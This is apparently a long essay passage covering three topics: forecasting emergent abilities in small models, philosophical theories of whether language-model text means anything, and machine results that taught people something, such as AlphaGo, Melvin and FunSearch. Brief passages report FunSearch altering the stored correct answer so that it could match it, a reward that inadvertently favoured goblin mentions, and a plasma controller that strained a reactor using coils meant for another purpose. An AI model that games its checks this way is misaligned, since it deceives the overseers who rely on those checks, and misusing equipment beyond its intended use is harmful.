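Howe tested this on small models that learn to copy repeated sequences. Before copying appears, the models form a simpler pattern of attention, to the token just before the current one. In the original experiment, copying appeared about 975 training steps after that pattern, so Howe fixed a rule that the gap would be between 825 and 1,125 steps. The rule was right for all ten new runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms in six runs that Howe had designed to prevent copying from developing.

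Howe also reports the rule's limits. In a language where the simpler pattern was useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where copying was impossible. Also requiring an early improvement in copying itself removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion. The new rule was right in all five of its own blind tests.

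A researcher has successfully forecast an emergent ability, though only in small models and in a single-author preprint. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84 percent of the way to the ability's appearance, so the forecaster had to run most of the simulation first. Such a warning can help someone pause a training run in time, but it hardly refutes the claim that the timing of the ability's appearance is weakly emergent.

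Howe also knew which ability to look for and what would come before it, because other researchers had already studied both in finished models. The rule predicts when copying will appear, but it could not have predicted an ability that nobody had thought of. To forecast emergent misalignment in 2024, someone would have had to suspect that training a model on bad code could change its answers about dictators, and then test that suspicion.

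## Whether words without a speaker mean anything

Someone who could forecast every word a model was going to write would still not know whether the words meant anything. Philosophers and literary critics were arguing about this long before language models existed, mostly with invented cases in which a sentence turns up without an author. To compare their views, take one true sentence, "prime numbers go on for ever", and let it come from four sources:

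- Waves run up a beach and drain away, leaving grooves in the sand that spell it out.
- A program picks six words at random from a list of 10,000 and happens to pick these, in this order. The chance of that on any one attempt is 1 in 10²⁴.
- A theorem prover works through statements about numbers. Whenever it proves one, it turns the statement into English by fixed rules and prints it.
- A language model writes it when a user asks for a fact about prime numbers.

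Nobody chose the sentence in any of these cases. Four views about where meaning comes from give different verdicts on them:

| Where meaning comes from | Waves | Random words | Theorem prover | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker's intention | No meaning | No meaning | Meaning, if the programmer's intention counts | No meaning, unless its makers or the model itself can intend it |
| The public meaning of words | No meaning | The words have it, the sentence doesn't | Meaning | Probably meaning |
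| Selection for a function | No meaning | The words have it, the sentence doesn't | Meaning, from its designer's purpose | The words have it; the model's inner states are in dispute |
| A reader | Meaning | Meaning | Meaning | Meaning |

### A speaker who means something

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, from the meaning of a signal, as when three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. The rings would still mean this if the conductor rang the bell three times by mistake.

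Grice also tried to say what the conductor has to do. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have some effect on an audience, such as producing a belief, and intends this to happen partly because the audience recognises her intention. Grice compared showing a husband a photograph of his wife with another man to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The husband would have learned something from the photograph even if he had found it on the floor, but he learns something from the drawing only if he sees that someone is trying to tell him.

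By this standard the waves and the random program mean nothing. The theorem prover is less clear, because its programmer wanted people to believe what it printed. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the similar case of a very precise thermometer, which can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. Its reading seems to refer to that temperature because its maker intended any number on the display to stand for a temperature. They doubt that this explanation works for language models. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's text meant anything.

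The example of the waves comes from *Protiv teorije*, the Croatian translation of Knapp and Michaels's 1982 essay in literary criticism, *Against Theory*. They imagine a walker who finds a verse of Wordsworth in the sand, then sees a wave wash up and leave the second verse beneath it. She can suppose that some agent is writing, perhaps the sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or she can put it down to accident. If it is an accident, Knapp and Michaels argue, the marks only look like words. Then scientists climb out of a submarine, cheering because their experiment has worked. The marks turn out to have an author, so they are words after all, even though the marks themselves have not changed. According to Pettersson, Knapp and Michaels apparently took their cue from the critic P. D. Juhl, who had earlier discussed texts typed by a monkey or worn into a rock by erosion.

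They concluded that a text means simply what its author intended. In June 2023 *Critical Inquiry*, which had published the essay, revived it for language models in a forum, *Again Theory* (2023), that included a piece called "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". According to Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, their position is that ChatGPT's output is not really text and that people who find meaning in it are deluded, though perhaps harmlessly.

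Katz, who teaches writing, points out that the theory fits some human authors badly too. A student may write an essay mainly to complete the assignment and get a good grade. Her teacher can often see which academic phrases she has borrowed and what she was trying to do with them, but she would not recognise the teacher's account as what she intended. Knapp and Michaels can reply that she at least intended to speak, which is true but doesn't settle what her essay means.

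John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, bears on whether a machine could intend anything by its words. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People pass him Chinese characters, and he follows the rules to find out which characters to pass back. His answers convince everyone outside that he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. Some critics reply that the man is only a part of the system, and that the whole room understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

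Even if Searle is right about understanding, people can produce meaningful sentences they don't understand. A printer who copies a Chinese menu without knowing the language still produces a menu. A defender of the intention view can say that the restaurant's owner meant the words. But in Searle's room, the rules produce new answers to new questions, so any particular answer may have no original author.

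The other thought experiment is from 2020, when the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and takes one islander's place. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything. As Lederman and Mahowald explain, Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, and that any sense in the octopus's small talk comes from the islander's interpretation.

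The bear example is less convincing now that chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They can learn from the great deal people have written about both, while the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. But good advice doesn't prove an intention to advise, so the rest of the argument still holds. Bunz (2026) similarly argues in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* that the way language models calculate meaning has a fundamentally different place in our world, even where it looks like ours on the surface.

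The intention view has more trouble explaining why such text is useful. Suppose someone follows a chatbot's instructions for restarting her boiler, and the boiler starts. If the text only resembled instructions, it is hard to say what she followed. A defender can answer that she supplied the intention herself, as a hiker can use an oddly shaped rock as a signpost. On this view, if she forwards the text to a neighbour, she is the one who means it. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot's marks guide people so much better than rocks do.

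### Words that keep their public meaning

An obvious explanation is that the chatbot's words already had meanings. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender and others, ties meaning to what one person intends to convey to another. Underwood (2021) accepts that language models did not represent their own purposes or another person's state of mind, but objects that representing these is only one aspect of language. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* argues that the models' success supports theories that treat meaning as collective. That support is fairly weak, because Bender and Koller also expected the octopus in their thought experiment to do well at ordinary conversation.

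In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) offer a more direct argument. It concerns reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. They adapt a 1981 example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill, and denied that the ant had depicted him. In their version, ants at a picnic trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" just as a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class.

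Luke's message is false, because Gödel proved this, not Peano. But it is false about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Luke met the name in a single mistaken sentence and knows nothing else about him, and his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, his word is connected to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano through a long chain of speakers; the ants have no such connection.

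Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she has still said something false, because her word "beech" refers to beeches. She relies on the history of the word and on experts who know the difference.

This undermines the argument that a language model can't refer to anything because it has only received strings of symbols. The strings came from people who used them to refer, and the model, like Luke, may not need to know how they did so. The account is harder to apply to "prime numbers go on for ever", because nobody can physically encounter a prime number, but the history of "prime" presumably leads back to a definition and to the people who used it.

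Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, which they think depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community. One reason to doubt that it does is, again, that it may lack the necessary intentions. Requiring a speaker to intend "Peano" to pick out whoever fits her beliefs would be too strong, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. A weaker requirement is that she intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as her community uses it. Luke meets this requirement, but ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model could, but they warn against holding machines to a higher standard than small children.

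They also imagine Izzy, who has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside, though he has never seen any of them. Someone could object that we grant his words meaning because he is a person with wishes of his own. So the example shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent words from having meaning, but it leaves open that something else might.

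### Where a new sentence gets its meaning

Lederman and Mahowald show how a model's words could have meaning even if the model belongs to no community and intends nothing. They start with a loose page that blows into a faulty photocopier. Nobody meant to make the copy, but it still refers to whatever the page referred to, because its marks descend from marks an author made. They call this derivative meaning.

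A program that copies single words at random from human writing also produces words with derivative meaning. But Lederman and Mahowald argue that if six of those words happen to form a sentence, the sentence itself has no derivative meaning, because nothing in the human writing explains how the words fit together. A different program might take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false and may be new, but it is meaningful because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. The sentences produced by Strachey's love-letter program are presumably meaningful for the same reason, since his patterns determine how the randomly chosen words fit together.

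Grammar alone does not make a sentence meaningful, as Lederman and Mahowald illustrate with "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." They propose that for a program's output to have meaning, the program must be sensitive to whether its source text is intelligible. A rough test is to ask what the program would produce if that text were different. A language model trained on sensible writing nearly always produces sensible writing, and one trained on gibberish would almost certainly produce gibberish. On this account, the model's sentence about primes has a meaning even if nobody had written it before.

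Lederman and Mahowald's own doubts concern new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference if nobody had ever called him that. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives that theory some credence should count the case as evidence that models have intentions.

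A less ambitious explanation is that a description can fix what a new name refers to, as when the police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. The description of Marion Starlight uses words with established meanings, and together they may single out Robespierre. This doesn't contradict the lesson of Luke's message, because "Peano" was already someone's name when Luke learned it. This explanation is harder to extend to how a model keeps using the name correctly when someone asks further questions.

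In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also argue that machines' words can refer because of facts outside the machine. They think the usual accounts of those facts are modelled too closely on human beings and need revising. According to Lederman and Mahowald, they propose in part that an output can be meaningful because of how its readers would understand it. Putnam's ant is a problem for this proposal, because a reader understands a sentence in the sand equally well whether a person or the wind put it there.

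Cappelen and Dever could reply that we should ask how readers would take the marks if they knew where the marks came from. The walker on the beach stops reading once she decides that the waves made the marks by accident, while someone who learns that a theorem prover printed the sentence has more reason to read it. This reply handles the case of the ant, but it makes meaning depend largely on the source of the marks, when it was supposed to depend on readers.

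People who hold the public-meaning view can accept the objection that if nobody means anything by the model's words, nobody has said that prime numbers go on for ever. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, separates whether a model's text is meaningful from what the model does with it, such as asserting or promising. The phrasebook sentence "My luggage has not arrived" is meaningful even though the publisher is not reporting missing luggage.

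### Meaning from selection

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains what signs mean by how they have been useful in the past. A honeybee that has found nectar does a dance that varies with the direction and distance of the flowers, and other bees fly there. Bees still dance and respond to dances because doing so helped past generations when the dance matched the nectar's position. A dance is therefore supposed to match that position, and it is false if it sends other bees to an empty field. Natural meaning does not allow for falsehood, so the dance has more than natural meaning, even though bees need not intend anything in Grice's sense.

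Millikan treats language in a similar way. People keep copying a word because using it has worked often enough for speakers and listeners. Grindrod applies this theory, along with Gareth Evans's account of names, to language models. He concludes that their outputs are meaningful even if the models have no mental states, because the outputs depend on a language that already existed. But on Evans's account, a model can use a name but can't be one of its "producers", the people whose dealings with the bearer keep the name attached to it. That would make "Marion Starlight" hard to explain.

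Whether training gives meaning to a model's internal states is a separate question. Training resembles selection in one way, since changes to the parameters are kept because of what they do, and Millikan counts learning as well as evolution as a source of functions. But for most of its training, a language model is adjusted to predict the next token better, so its internal states are kept because they fit what people write. If every book contained the sentence "prime numbers end at seventy", training would favour that sentence just as strongly. So the states that produce "prime numbers go on for ever" seem to be about text rather than numbers.

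Later training may change this. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that training on human ratings is what connects a model's words to the world, because the raters apply a standard of truth. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training write text that seems just as meaningful. Raters also reward the answers they like, which are not always true. The case that a model's words are about numbers looks better when a proof checker provides the reward, because what training preserves then depends on whether the answers were right.

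For selection to give a sign meaning, something must also use the sign as a guide. OpenAI's reward favoured mentions of goblins, so in a sense those mentions had the function of earning reward. But nobody used them to learn about goblins in the way that bees use the dance to find nectar.

Opponents of this view often cite an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by accident, produces an exact copy of Davidson, which walks away and talks as he did. The copy has no history of selection, so on Millikan's theory its words mean nothing. The same would be true of a language model if someone set its parameters at random and they happened to match a trained model's exactly.

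Millikan accepts this consequence. She holds that whether something has a function depends on its history, just as a perfect forgery differs from a genuine banknote only in where it came from. The reply is coherent, but it makes meaning irrelevant to much of what users care about. If someone lost the labels on the two models, nobody could tell which one produced meaningful text, and the answers would be equally useful.

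### Readers who make the meaning

The critic Roland Barthes argued in his 1967 essay "The Death of the Author" that a text gets its unity from its reader, not its origin. Jorge Luis Borges had already treated a similar idea humorously in his 1939 story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", in which a twentieth-century Frenchman writes some pages that match Cervantes word for word. The narrator finds them much richer than the original. He thinks that calling history the mother of truth is empty praise in Cervantes but a bold idea from a contemporary of the philosopher William James.

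For critics of this kind, a missing author matters little. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) discusses shows made by NotebookLM, a Google program that turns documents into conversations between two artificial hosts, including some generated from an empty PDF. One show was prompted to include a quotation, but the only one it contained was "xx". The paper argues that the author's intention may be gone, but everything else that critics study remains, including the text and what readers make of it. It admits at one point that its interpretation may be going too far.

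In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) tested whether people recognise pictures made by AI and how highly they rate them. The participants were 46 Polish master's students with a background in cognitive or computer science. They first rated four pictures, two by AI and two by human artists, on a scale from 1 ("I do not like this image at all") to 5 ("I like this image very much"). Next they saw five pairs and said which picture in each came from AI. Finally they saw three single pictures and judged whether AI had made each one.

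| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating four pictures | AI 3.3, human 3.2 on average |
| Finding the AI picture in a pair | 75.2% correct; from 50% to 93.5% for individual pairs |
| Judging a single picture | 46.4% correct; from 21.7% to 67.4% for individual pictures |

The students did much better when they could compare two pictures. With single pictures they did no better than guessing, and 78 percent failed to spot that AI had made a picture of a melancholy puppy in a diner. The difference in the average ratings was not statistically significant.

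These results depend heavily on a few pictures. The AI pictures in the recognition tasks came from OpenAI's own social media posts, so the company had presumably chosen good ones. The easiest pair was Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* and an AI variation on it, and anyone who knew the painting could pick out the variation. Without that pair, the success rate falls to about 71 percent. In the ratings, one AI picture scored 3.9 to its human counterpart's 2.7, while the other scored 3.0 to its counterpart's 3.4. With only two pictures of each kind, similar average ratings are weak evidence that AI pictures in general are as good as human ones.

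The students rated how much they liked the pictures, not what the pictures meant. An earlier experiment that Gajewska describes, by Ragot, Martin and Cojean in 2020, came closer to measuring meaning. People gave paintings higher scores for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when told that a human had made them, though the effects were small. So viewers seem to find more meaning in a picture when they think a person made it, rather as Borges's narrator does with Menard's text. Someone who thinks readers make the meaning can accept this, since the label changes how viewers interpret the picture and therefore what it means.

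But if meaning is only a reader's response, the sentence from the waves means as much as the sentence from the theorem prover. A reader in the right mood could find "prime numbers end at seventy" just as profound. On this view, a user of the TempleOS oracle who finds advice in a string of random words has made no mistake. We therefore can't distinguish a reader who has found an insight from one who has imagined a pattern that isn't there.

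An idea's origin need not determine its worth. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene as a ring after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained their results, and nobody had to decide what the dream meant. In the same way, a reader can sensibly take an idea from random words and then check it. The reader still needs the check, because a sense that the text is significant doesn't show that the idea is good.

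A reader can also test how much of an output's significance comes from her. A friend could give her ten texts, one from the system and nine made of random words arranged in similar patterns, without telling her which is which. If she finds as much significance in the random texts, then what she found in the system's text came from her.

### Evidence of what nobody meant to report

Natural meaning doesn't require a speaker or a sympathetic reader. An output is evidence of a fact if the output would probably have been different had the fact not held. Smoke is evidence of fire because there would usually be no smoke without a fire.

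This test needs a slight change for the sentence about primes, because prime numbers could not have come to an end. We can ask instead whether each source would also produce false statements of the same kind. The waves and the random program are as likely to produce a false sentence as a true one, so their sentence is no evidence about primes, even though it is true. The theorem prover prints only what it has proved, so if its rules are sound, it will never print that prime numbers end at seventy. Its output is therefore excellent evidence.

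A language model falls somewhere between, and we can measure how good its evidence is. There are 900 three-digit numbers, and 143 of them are prime. A model that labels all of them prime is right 143 times, but its answer gives no evidence about whether a number is prime, because it would be the same for any number. Suppose a better model labels 95 percent of the primes prime, and also 5 percent of the other 757 numbers. It will answer "prime" about 174 times and be right about 136 times. An answer of "prime" from this model raises the chance that a number is prime from 16 percent to 78 percent, whether or not the model means anything by the word.

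An output can also be evidence of something different from what its words mean. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the sentence is false, but it may be good evidence that people often mention Sydney and Australia together. ChatGPT's goblins were evidence of a fault in a reward. The output of Bird and Layzell's accidental radio was evidence of nearby computers from the start, since its signals would presumably have stopped if someone had switched those computers off. But nobody had built the circuit to detect them, and the researchers could not read its output that way until they had worked out what it was doing.

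## Machine results that taught people something

People usually have to study a machine's result before they can learn from it, as with Bird and Layzell's radio. An output adds to what people know only once they can tell that it is correct and new to them, and it can surprise them without being either.

Many of the theorists surveyed in *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) hold that creativity requires more than novelty, because a random process can produce "original nonsense". The survey also describes the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between an idea that is new to the person who has it and one that is new in history. A program can likewise teach its makers something that other people have known for decades.

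### What players learned from Go and poker programs

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Dharna and colleagues reproduce an account by David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team. He says players learn from an early age to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some people thought the person placing the program's stones had made a mistake.

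Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, was watching in DeepMind's London office as his colleague Lucas Baker explained the games. Baker paused, then tried to work out why the program had chosen the move. The group spent the next hour or two guessing at the plan behind it. The program's makers had not thought of the idea themselves, and at first they could not tell whether it was good.

AlphaGo won the game, and Silver credits the move. But one win is weak evidence that a move was good, since a strong player can win in spite of a mistake. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, provided better evidence. It learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Silver recalls that during 40 days of training it found the joseki (standard sequences of corner moves) that people play, then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that nobody knew. Since the program found the human joseki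 without copying them, they seem to reflect something about Go and not just a shared habit. Its later changes suggest that people had settled on some of them too soon. Top players now study the program's alternatives.

Poker players had a similar experience in 2017, when a program called Libratus beat leading professionals. With 100 dollars in the pot, a person might bet between 25 and 150 dollars, but Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Experts knew they could make such bets but had ignored the tactic because they associated it with bad players. Noam Brown, who led the project, says many of the professionals left the competition intending to use it more. They learned that very large bets were good if a player made them at the right moments and with the right mixture of hands.

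Delacroix would credit any originality here to the people who recognized the value of such moves. But those people still learned something from the programs that neither they nor the programmers had known.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much Go players had learned. They took 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo, another superhuman program, chose its own move, and they compared the chances of winning after its move and after the human's. If KataGo's move gave a 52 percent chance and the human's 49 percent, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

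The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The average gain was about 0.6 percentage points a move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, the gains would add up to roughly 18 percentage points.

Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that made it different from every earlier game in the records. Before superhuman programs arrived, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards the gap shrank to 0.09 points.

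The players seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than only memorising the programs' moves. About 40 percent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and when the researchers excluded those, the remaining moves had still improved. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 about 99 percent of games differed from every earlier game. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

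The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether new moves caused the improvement or only accompanied it. The scores also measure quality by KataGo's evaluations. These are probably the best available, because the program plays much better than people do, but relying on them would be a serious problem if it merely favoured its own style.

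### An experiment that its designer thought impossible

In Go, a win is some evidence that a strange move was sound. But Mario Krenn, a physicist then working in Vienna, got a strange result from a program that only simulated experiments. The experiments involved entanglement, in which measurements on separate particles agree more closely than classical physics allows. Krenn explains the "dimension" of entanglement with colours. In a two-dimensional pair of photons, both are red or both are green, and in a three-dimensional pair both can also be blue.

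In 2014 Krenn wrote a program, called Melvin, that could calculate what each piece of equipment in his laboratory does to light. It put pieces together at random, calculated the result, and saved useful combinations to use as parts in later attempts. Krenn let it use two crystals, each able to produce a three-dimensional entangled pair of photons. He assumed that combining them could give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. When he came back a week later, the program had found an arrangement with ten.

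The limit of nine followed from Krenn's unnoticed assumption that each crystal would supply one pair of photons, which no law of physics required. In Melvin's arrangement, both pairs could come from the first crystal or both from the second, and the light's paths overlapped so that nothing recorded which. Quantum mechanics treats these two histories as a superposition, which supplies an extra possibility. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) describes the crucial part of the set-up as "allowed but not enforced" by the people running the program.

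Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, took several days to discover that the program had found a technique from a 1991 experiment by Zou, Wang and Mandel. Krenn had not known about the technique, and people had missed how much entanglement they could create with it.

Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016), in *Entanglement by Path Identity*, set out the general method. In one version there are four crystals and four paths, a, b, c and d:

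| Crystal | Photons it can produce | Paths they take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two horizontally polarised | a and c |
| 2 | Two horizontally polarised | b and d |
| 3 | Two vertically polarised | a and b |
| 4 | Two vertically polarised | c and d |

The experimenters set the laser so that two pairs appear at a time, and keep only the cases in which they detect one photon in every path. This happens if crystals 1 and 2 fire together, or if 3 and 4 do. With any other combination, at least one path is empty. If 1 and 3 fire, for example, path a gets two photons and path d gets none. Nothing reveals which of the two successful combinations occurred, so the photons end up in the state

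(|HHHH⟩ + |VVVV⟩)/√2

in which all four are horizontal or all four are vertical. No crystal produced an entangled pair. In the older method, experimenters start with entangled pairs and then erase the information about where each photon came from. Here, as Hochrainer, Lahiri and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity*, put it, that information "is never born in the first place."

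According to the 2016 paper, the simplest case of the method was already a common way to make entangled pairs. Physicists had been using it without seeing that it was one of a large family. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that none of the paper's authors invented its theoretical idea, and that they had only analysed the computer's output. That is modest, since the output was a single arrangement of equipment and the authors worked out the principle behind it.

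They also found a connection between photon experiments and graph theory, the mathematics of networks, that the program was not searching for. When they counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon sources, they got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory. For example, they are the numbers of ways to draw up a league's fixtures for two, four, six and eight teams, ignoring the order of the rounds. Physicists now translate questions about photons into questions about graphs, answer them and translate the answers back.

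All this could still have been an error in the simulator, so the laboratory results matter. Kysela, Erhard and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity*, used three crystals to make three-dimensional pairs. The states they produced matched the intended ones with a fidelity of 85 to 90 percent.

A second program, PyTheus, proposed something more startling. Physicists can entangle two photons that have never met, but they usually start with two entangled pairs and make a special joint measurement on one photon from each. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) included a "very surprising" design that needed neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement. Wang, Hou and colleagues built it and reported the results in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024). They measured 2.27, with an uncertainty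 of 0.08, for a quantity that cannot exceed 2 if the photons merely carry shared instructions. They also got the effect, more weakly, when they detected only one of the two helper photons.

Language models have since been used at an earlier stage of the process. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (Arlt, Krenn and Gu, 2025) reports designs for entangling up to eight photons at distant sites. Language-model agents proposed the initial research directions, PyTheus found the designs, and the researchers interpreted and generalised them. These larger designs are still proposals.

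### Results that people can read

Krenn could learn from Melvin's output because it was a list of equipment he could study piece by piece. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, has a similar advantage because it searches for short programs rather than directly for answers.

It worked on the cap set problem, which the card game Set illustrates. Each of the 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest has 20 cards. Nobody knows how large a cap set can be when the cards have many more features.

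In FunSearch, a language model writes and rewrites a small program that gives every card a priority. Ordinary code then builds a collection in order of priority, and a checker confirms that it contains no set, so nobody has to trust the model. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, says the models they used were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem.

When the researchers read one successful program for a related kind of collection, they noticed that it used a feature's position in the list only through the remainder after dividing by 4. This suggested, correctly, that the collection had a hidden symmetry. They then told FunSearch to look only for symmetric collections and soon found much larger ones, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years in the known lower limit for cap sets. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked with them, said of FunSearch's solutions: "When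 I study them, I learn something." The symmetry would have been much harder to spot in a bare list of cards, even though the list would have been just as correct.

The same kind of search also produced useless surprises. According to Novikov, FunSearch once found where the computer's memory held the correct answer and changed it to make it easier to match, which looks like a success until somebody reads the code.

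In another DeepMind project, researchers trained a network to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place in a Swiss fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds. The reactor's physicists had doubted this was possible, but the network did it partly with coils meant for a different purpose, which strained the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again, though they had still learned something true about their reactor. The researchers then removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and it managed without them.

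### Counting what the system already had

Melvin's toolbox and rules are on record, so Krenn could be sure that nobody had given it Mandel's technique. A language model is much harder to check, because its training data may have included the relevant papers or a user may have supplied the key facts.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the discovery that surprised readers may have been the group's work. Claude could still have added something, such as a connection the group had missed. To find out, one would have to compare Claude's output with everything it had received, including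 what the group told it, rather than with what the public knew.

A milder version of this happened with the Erdős problems, hundreds of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. GPT-5 found solutions to ten of them in published papers that the owner of a website listing the problems had not known about. An OpenAI executive mistakenly announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Its work was useful and told people something they did not know, but the knowledge already existed.

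Ideas are harder to trace than solutions. The AI Scientist, a system that plans and runs experiments and writes papers about the results, produced hundreds of papers in a week. One proposed studying grokking by measuring how far a network can compress what it has learned. Months later, human researchers independently published essentially the same idea, developed in more depth and better executed. Jeff Clune, who worked on the system, speculated that the system and the researchers had drawn on the same earlier research. That seems likely, and it would explain why the machine's proposal was sensible, though the proposal was still new when it appeared.

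Turning a promising idea into a finding is also difficult. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. Two cases cannot show what agents are unable to do, but they suggest that agents can be better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones would answer the question. FunSearch did not have to make such decisions, because people had chosen a problem for which a short program could test for success.

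### Mathematics after the checker

Mathematics suits machines because programs, as well as people, can check proofs. Dharna and colleagues report that people working with AI have settled long-standing Erdős conjectures, and that AI has solved some other important open problems by itself. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors.

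If Lean accepts a proof, a reader doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. She still has to check that the theorem, as written in Lean, is the one she cares about, since a mistake in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. If a manuscript has no formal proof, she has to read the whole argument or find an expert who will, and checking 722 manuscripts could take many experts. Until someone has checked the argument, the result is a promising claim, even if the model has a good record.

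A checked proof is evidence that its theorem is true, as smoke is evidence of fire, even if nobody understands the proof. The four-colour theorem started philosophers arguing about whether such evidence is enough. It says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements can occur in the smallest map that needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and no person could check it by hand.

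Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing the idea of proof. Mathematicians had expected to survey a proof, meaning to go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody had done this for the four-colour theorem. Their confidence in it depended partly on evidence that computers are reliable, much as a physicist's confidence in a result depends on her instruments. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now contained an experimental element.

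The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check a proof, not what makes it one, so a proof checked another way is just as good. Computers probably did not introduce the experimental element either. A mathematician who works through a very long argument relies on her memory, her notes and her colleagues' competence, all of which fail more often than computers do. Most of Tymoczko's original worry became less pressing in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that the program Coq could check from start to finish. Trust in the proof now depends on a fairly small and well-tested piece of software.

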